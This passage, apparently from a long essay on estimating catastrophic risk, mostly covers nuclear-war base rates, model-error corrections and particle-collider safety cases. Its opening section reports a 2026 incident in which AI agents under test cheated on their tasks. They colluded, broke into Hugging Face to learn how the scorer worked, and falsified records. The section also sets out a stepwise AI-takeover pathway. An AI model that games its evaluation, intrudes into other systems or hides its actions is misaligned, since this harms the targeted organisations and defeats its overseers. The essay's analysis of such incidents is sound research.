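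### Were the AI incidents of 2026 close calls?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible because of errors in the test. The agents tried to cheat. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

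| Step towards an AI takeover | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue an aim that their developers did not intend | Yes, cheating on the test |
| Agents meant to be isolated cooperate | Yes, about 1,200 exchanged messages |
| They break into another organisation's systems | Yes, about 700 took part |
| They conceal what they are doing | Partly, with small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records METR examined |
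| They try to gain lasting power over people | No sign of this |
| They keep operating when people try to stop them | Not shown, though METR's evidence covers only the period to 13 July |
| They control weapons or essential services | No report of this |

The first four rows are enough to make the incident a close call, but a catastrophe would have required more than one further failure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The July agents showed early forms of several of these abilities, but their joint effort lasted only days.

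The attack ended in a less reassuring way than the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which officials resolved by comparing the warnings with working sensors. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended around 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July, so a safeguard did act, but by then the attack had already lost most of its participants for some other reason.

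The evidence is better than for almost any nuclear close call. METR had about 1,300 records made at the time, including the agents' written reasoning, rather than memories published decades later. But agents had falsified parts of some records, and METR had to use unreliable AI tools to read so much material. It could not question the main model involved. It also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which an analyst would need to know to estimate the chance of escalation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, but METR did not check them.

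Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In her account, agents would next have to establish a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company. They would then have to bring in newer models, gain control of the company's AI development as people handed over more work, and use governments' dependence on AI to seize power. She thinks frontier agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months.

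Her phrase describes a distance, which is easily mistaken for a probability. If each of the four remaining steps had a 90 percent chance, the chance of takeover would be 66 percent, but if each had a 10 percent chance, it would be 1 in 10,000. A commenter on her post suggests a simpler reading, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and cooperation and concealment happened to be useful. If so, better tests and stricter isolation might prevent much of the behaviour. But avoiding shutdown might also be useful to a system that tries hard enough to complete a task.

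The incident is evidence about the third condition in Carlsmith's chain, since a leading developer trained agents that broke rules in pursuit of a goal the developer did not intend. It is also a small example of the behaviour in the fourth condition, although nothing in METR's account suggests damage anywhere near $1 trillion. It provides almost no evidence about the fifth, because nobody had to regain control from a system that could resist.

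### Why the incidents do not give a rate

If an incident on this scale has happened once in a year, the 95 percent range for the underlying rate runs from about one every 40 years to more than five a year. This assumes a constant rate, which is unlikely while developers keep releasing more capable models and giving them more work. If the rate doubled every six months, there would be, on average, four times as many incidents next year as this year.

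Counting agents instead of incidents would not help, because the 700 that joined the attack were in contact with one another and shared the same test. They are not 700 separate pieces of evidence, just as the three meltdowns at Fukushima were not three separate disasters. Counting a wider range of incidents would not help either, because Laplace's rule takes no account of what kind of event is counted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. None caused an existential catastrophe, and Laplace's rule would give a 49 percent chance that at least one of the next 44 will. It would give the same answer for 44 typing errors, and nearly the same for any other harmless run followed by one of equal length.

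The 44 cases also can't be converted into a rate. Analysts can divide reactor accidents by years of operation, but nobody publishes the total hours that AI agents have worked. If agents did ten times as much work next year and caused twice as many incidents, the rate per hour would fall by four-fifths, but the world would have twice as many incidents to contain, perhaps involving more capable systems. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If companies also published how much their agents were used, analysts could calculate a rate for each generation of models, but they would still have to judge how far it applied to the next.

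## Combining the estimates and reporting the result

An analyst of nuclear war can get one estimate from the survival record and another from a pathway model. To combine them, she checks whether the pathway estimate fits the record, allows for the chance that the model is wrong, and then decides how much weight to give each estimate.

### Testing a pathway estimate against the record

If a pathway estimate is right, the record so far should not be very surprising. The 2013 model of war by false alarm covers warning systems and procedures that Barrett and colleagues treat as in place since about 1975, so the record is 51 years without such a war. The last column covers only the years since 2012, when the model's data end.

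| Annual rate in the 2013 model | Chance of no such war in 51 years | Chance of no such war in 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (lower limit) | 99% | 99.7% |
| 0.9% (median) | 63% | 88% |
| 2% (mean) | 36% | 76% |
| 7% (upper limit) | 3% | 38% |

The 51-year record is strong evidence against only the highest rates in the range. It favours the lowest rate over the mean by less than 3 to 1, although the mean is a hundred times the lowest rate. Fitting the record is therefore weak evidence for a model, and an estimate of one in a billion would fit it best.

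The test can still change the average substantially. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.3, 0.9, 2 or 7 percent, a rough approximation of the model with the same median and mean. After 51 years without a war, the chance that the rate is 7 percent falls from 20 percent to 1 percent, and the average rate falls from 2 to 0.6 percent.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on catastrophes with very low estimated probabilities, recommends also testing a model against smaller and more common events. In the 2013 model, the median rate of ordinary false alarms that reach a country's leaders is about 1 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one since 1975 was 40 percent, and one case is known, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. The model passes this test too, but a single case is weak evidence.

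### Counting the peace only once

An estimate may already account for the absence of war. Lundgren, for example, lowered his estimates for Cold War crises because none of them produced a trigger for nuclear war. An analyst who lowered his result again because the Cold War ended without a nuclear war would be counting the same evidence twice.

Counting the same survival record twice can cause a large error. The analyst who thought the annual risk was equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 percent lowered her probability for the higher risk to about a third after 81 years without a nuclear war. If she applied the same 81 years again, it would fall to 19 percent, as if she had seen 162 years without a nuclear war.

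The 2013 model partly has this problem. Barrett and colleagues used Laplace's rule to estimate how often officials pass a false alarm to leaders and how often leaders then launch, and they entered zero past launches. For calm periods, the inputs already include the peace up to 2012, so only the 14 years since then are new evidence. With the five rates above, those 14 years lower the average from 2 percent to 1.3 percent instead of 0.6 percent. For crises, the model starts from an even chance of launch and does not use past restraint at that step, so more of the record is new evidence. The correct average therefore lies somewhere between 0.6 and 1.3 percent.

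To find this kind of double counting, an analyst can ask which inputs would have been different if a war had happened.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write the full probability as

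P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound. The first term is the report's estimate multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second term is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by a fallback estimate of the probability of catastrophe in that case.

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

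For nuclear war, suppose a pathway model gives 0.01 percent a year and the analyst is 90 percent confident in it. She uses 0.6 percent as a fallback, the estimate from the survival record with the Jeffreys prior. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.01 plus 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.07 percent a year, and nearly all of it comes from the fallback. The table shows how the result changes with her confidence in the model and with the fallback.

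| Confidence in the model | Fallback of 0.09% | Fallback of 0.6% | Fallback of 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.31% | 0.61% |
| 90% | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.13% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The correction matters much less when the model's estimate is high. If the model gave 1 percent a year, with the same 90 percent confidence and 0.6 percent fallback, the combined estimate would be 0.96 percent a year.

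Ord and colleagues judge how likely a flaw is by separating three sources of error. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about radioactive heat. The model may leave out something the theory covers. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The arithmetic may also be wrong, as when a Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

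They also looked for error rates in published research. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is a minimum for the share that are flawed. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

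Models of nuclear war probably fail more often than that, because they have to predict what frightened people will do. Even the arithmetic can be wrong, as it was in Graves's estimate. If an analyst is 95 percent sure of her theory, 90 percent sure of the model given the theory, and 98 percent sure of the arithmetic, she should be about 84 percent sure that all three are right.

### The particle colliders

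Ord and colleagues apply their formula to two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. One worry about Brookhaven was that a collision might create a clump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space. Any dangerous clumps would end up inside new stars and destroy them, so the observed number of exploding stars puts an upper limit on how often such clumps form. The physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

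That argument has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent. The risk from a mistake would then exceed the published limit unless the fallback estimate was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

Five years after the collider began running, Tegmark and Bostrom argued that its safety case was wrong to ignore the selection effect, and they calculated a new limit. Thomas has since argued that survivors need no such correction. Whether the mistake was in the safety case or in Tegmark and Bostrom's correction, specialists had published a flawed argument about the end of the world.

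The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was black holes, and physicists answered it with three arguments. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If they lost their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A catastrophe would require all three arguments to fail. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The true chance is higher because the arguments depend on some of the same physics.

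Ord and colleagues did not think this was enough. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million, given the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had given a reason to think it was. The collider has since run for years without harm, but that record is too short to distinguish a risk of 1 in 6.5 million from zero.

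*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so in practice the figure means only that the risk is zero if the argument is right.

### Choosing a fallback

The obvious objection is that the fallback probability is arbitrary. Ord and colleagues admit they have very little idea what it should be for a collider. If one person chooses 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a billion, the formula's answers may differ by a factor of a million.

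They reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any fallback will be higher, so allowing for error raises it. This gives the direction of the correction but not its size. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism for disaster, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it. Doubt about their own method has a limited effect, since even someone who gives it only a 10 percent chance of being right should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

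The survival record makes the fallback less arbitrary for nuclear war, but it would be misleading for extinction. Suppose an analyst puts the risk of extinction through nuclear war at one in a million a year, is 90 percent confident in that estimate, and uses Laplace's 1.2 percent as her fallback. She would get 0.12 percent a year, or 11 percent a century. Almost all of that comes from the fallback, which uses no information about extinction and gives it the same probability as war. It is better to apply the formula separately to the chance of war and to the chance that a war ends in extinction.

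A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so a model's failure doesn't show that the danger is real. The fallback estimate should therefore be what the analyst would believe if she learned only that the model had failed.

### Averaging or updating

The model error formula is a weighted average that weights the model by the analyst's confidence in it. If she trusted the survival record and the pathway model equally, she would average 0.6 and 0.01 percent and get 0.31 percent a year.

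Averaging two estimates is defensible when both cover the same event over the same period, they come from mostly separate evidence, and one of them is probably about right. Hellman's 2008 estimate fails the first condition because it covers only wars that grow out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, so averaging it with an estimate for all nuclear wars would make no sense.

The result also depends on the kind of average. If an analyst treats the two figures as noisy measurements of one rate, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, she would multiply them and take the square root. This gives 0.08 percent, a quarter of the ordinary average. The ordinary average is safer when she suspects that one of the methods has failed completely.

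The alternative is to use the base rate as a prior and update it with the pathway evidence. Beard and colleagues see this as one of the better uses for simple historical estimates. The analyst has to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the rate of war were higher and if it were lower.

The analyst described earlier, after 81 years of peace, gives a one in three chance to an annual risk of 1 percent and otherwise believes it is 0.1 percent, for an average of 0.39 percent. She then learns that a false alarm reached the last check in a country's warning system, which held. In the example of a leaky and a sound system, the alarm and the successful check together favoured the leaky system by 2.6 to 1. But she has already counted the absence of war, so she needs the ratio among histories without a war, which is 3.5 to 1. If that ratio also applies to her two rates, her probability for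 the higher one rises to 63 percent and her average to 0.66 percent a year.

Updating is the better method when the evidence consists of particular facts, such as a close call or a missing safeguard, whose probability an analyst can judge at each possible rate. It works badly when she has only another researcher's final figure, because she can't tell how much of the evidence behind it she has already used. In that case, averaging is a reasonable substitute. With either method, she should give the survival record less weight if conditions have changed a lot since it began.

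### How researchers rate the methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods on four criteria. These were rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles and reports doubt), accessibility (how easily a small research group can use it) and utility (how much it helps policymakers). The table includes seven of the ten methods.

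| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
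| Structured expert panels | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

A Bayesian network resembles a fault tree, but the probability of each step can depend on the others. For example, it can account for a crisis making both false alarms and launches more likely. One review found no Bayesian networks that had been used to estimate existential risk.

One paper compared the methods and found none that was best on every criterion. It suggested that researchers make more use of structured panels, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and revise their answers. It also criticised researchers for often repeating poor estimates when better ones exist.

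In his reply, Baum notes that the methods with the best results are generally the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept this trade-off but argue that researchers could easily do better on both counts. Their argument has some merit, since stating a range and listing the inputs takes almost no effort. But the ratings are informal judgements about methods, and nobody has checked them against outcomes. The 1975 reactor study took a skilled team three years and still gave a rate several times too low.

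Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, who had reviewed the same problem earlier, proposed giving the results of every method to one panel of experts to form an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues object that this would blend very different approaches and could lose what each contributes. An analyst can avoid much of that loss by publishing the separate estimates alongside the combined one.

### Which decisions need the level of risk

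Some decisions can be made without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Baum argues that if a measure reduces the risk and has no drawbacks, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. One example might be a better way for early-warning officers in two countries to check an alarm with each other. If two measures against the same danger have similar costs and side effects, choosing between them only requires knowing which reduces the risk more.

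The absolute level of a risk matters when people must choose between reducing it and working on other dangers. Halving a risk of 1 percent a year removes 100 times as much risk as halving one of 0.01 percent a year. The level also matters when someone must decide whether a benefit justifies a danger, as with particle colliders.

Judging a measure that lowers one risk but raises another requires estimates of both effects. Baum gives launch alert levels and disarmament as examples. Supporters of disarmament stress how destructive a nuclear war would be, while opponents stress that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, and both may be right. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be one major war a century, killing 100 million people, and that with them there is one every 500 years, killing a billion. The weapons would then raise the average toll from 1 million to 2 million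 deaths a year. If the nuclear war killed 400 million instead, they would lower it to 800,000. Baum once concluded from a comparison of this kind that rapid disarmament was safer, but he later doubted the analysis, partly because it left out the long-term future of civilisation.

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three uses of a probability that need different degrees of accuracy. Deciding whether a measure is worth its cost needs a fairly accurate figure. Getting different groups to work together may need only a limit that all of them accept. Setting priorities may need only a ranking. For example, they cite an estimate of 1 in 10 million a year (0.001 percent a century) for an asteroid impact that would cause extinction. Assuming a 1 percent annual chance of nuclear war, the estimates of existential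 risk from such a war ran from about 0.01 to 0.6 percent a century, so the asteroid ranks lower even at the bottom of that range.

### Checking a published figure

A reader can learn most of what they need to know about a published probability by asking seven questions. The last column gives the answers for the 2013 model's mean of 2 percent a year.

| Question | Answer for the 2013 model |
|---|---|
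| What event does it cover? | A launch by the United States or Russia after a false warning, not nuclear war in general |
| Over what period? | One year, assuming conditions like those of 1975 to 2012 |
| Which past cases supply the frequencies? | American alarms from 1977 to 1983, used for both countries |
| Where does each conditional probability come from? | Laplace's rule for passing on an alarm and for launching, with no past launches |
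| Which input changes the answer most? | Among the most important are the launch decision and the time available for it |
| How does it treat unknown pathways? | It leaves them out, which may make the figure too low |
| What is the range? | 0.02 to 7%, with a median of 0.9% |

Published estimates leave the question about unknown pathways unanswered more often than any other. Analysts can narrow this gap, but not close it, by following the National Academies' advice to include every class of scenario they can envision. They can also add an allowance for the rest. American regulators' reactor models missed 30 percent of the notable precursors in one decade. If a war model missed 30 percent of the total risk, an analyst would have to multiply its result by about 1.4. That proportion is only a guess for nuclear war, but leaving out the allowance amounts to assuming that the model missed nothing.

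An analyst reporting her own result should state how likely the event is separately from how confident she is in the estimate. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of terms for likelihood and another for confidence. The analyst should also avoid false precision. To do this, Barrett and colleagues gave most of their results to one significant digit.

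A wide range needs particular care because, as Rowe and Beard point out, policymakers may take it as a sign that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk, even though a high upper limit is itself a reason for concern. Their own example shows how easily a range can be distorted when it is repeated. They quote the 2013 model as giving 0.001 to 7 percent a year, but the lower figure comes from the version in which leaders launch only during a crisis, and the upper one from the version in which they might launch at any time.
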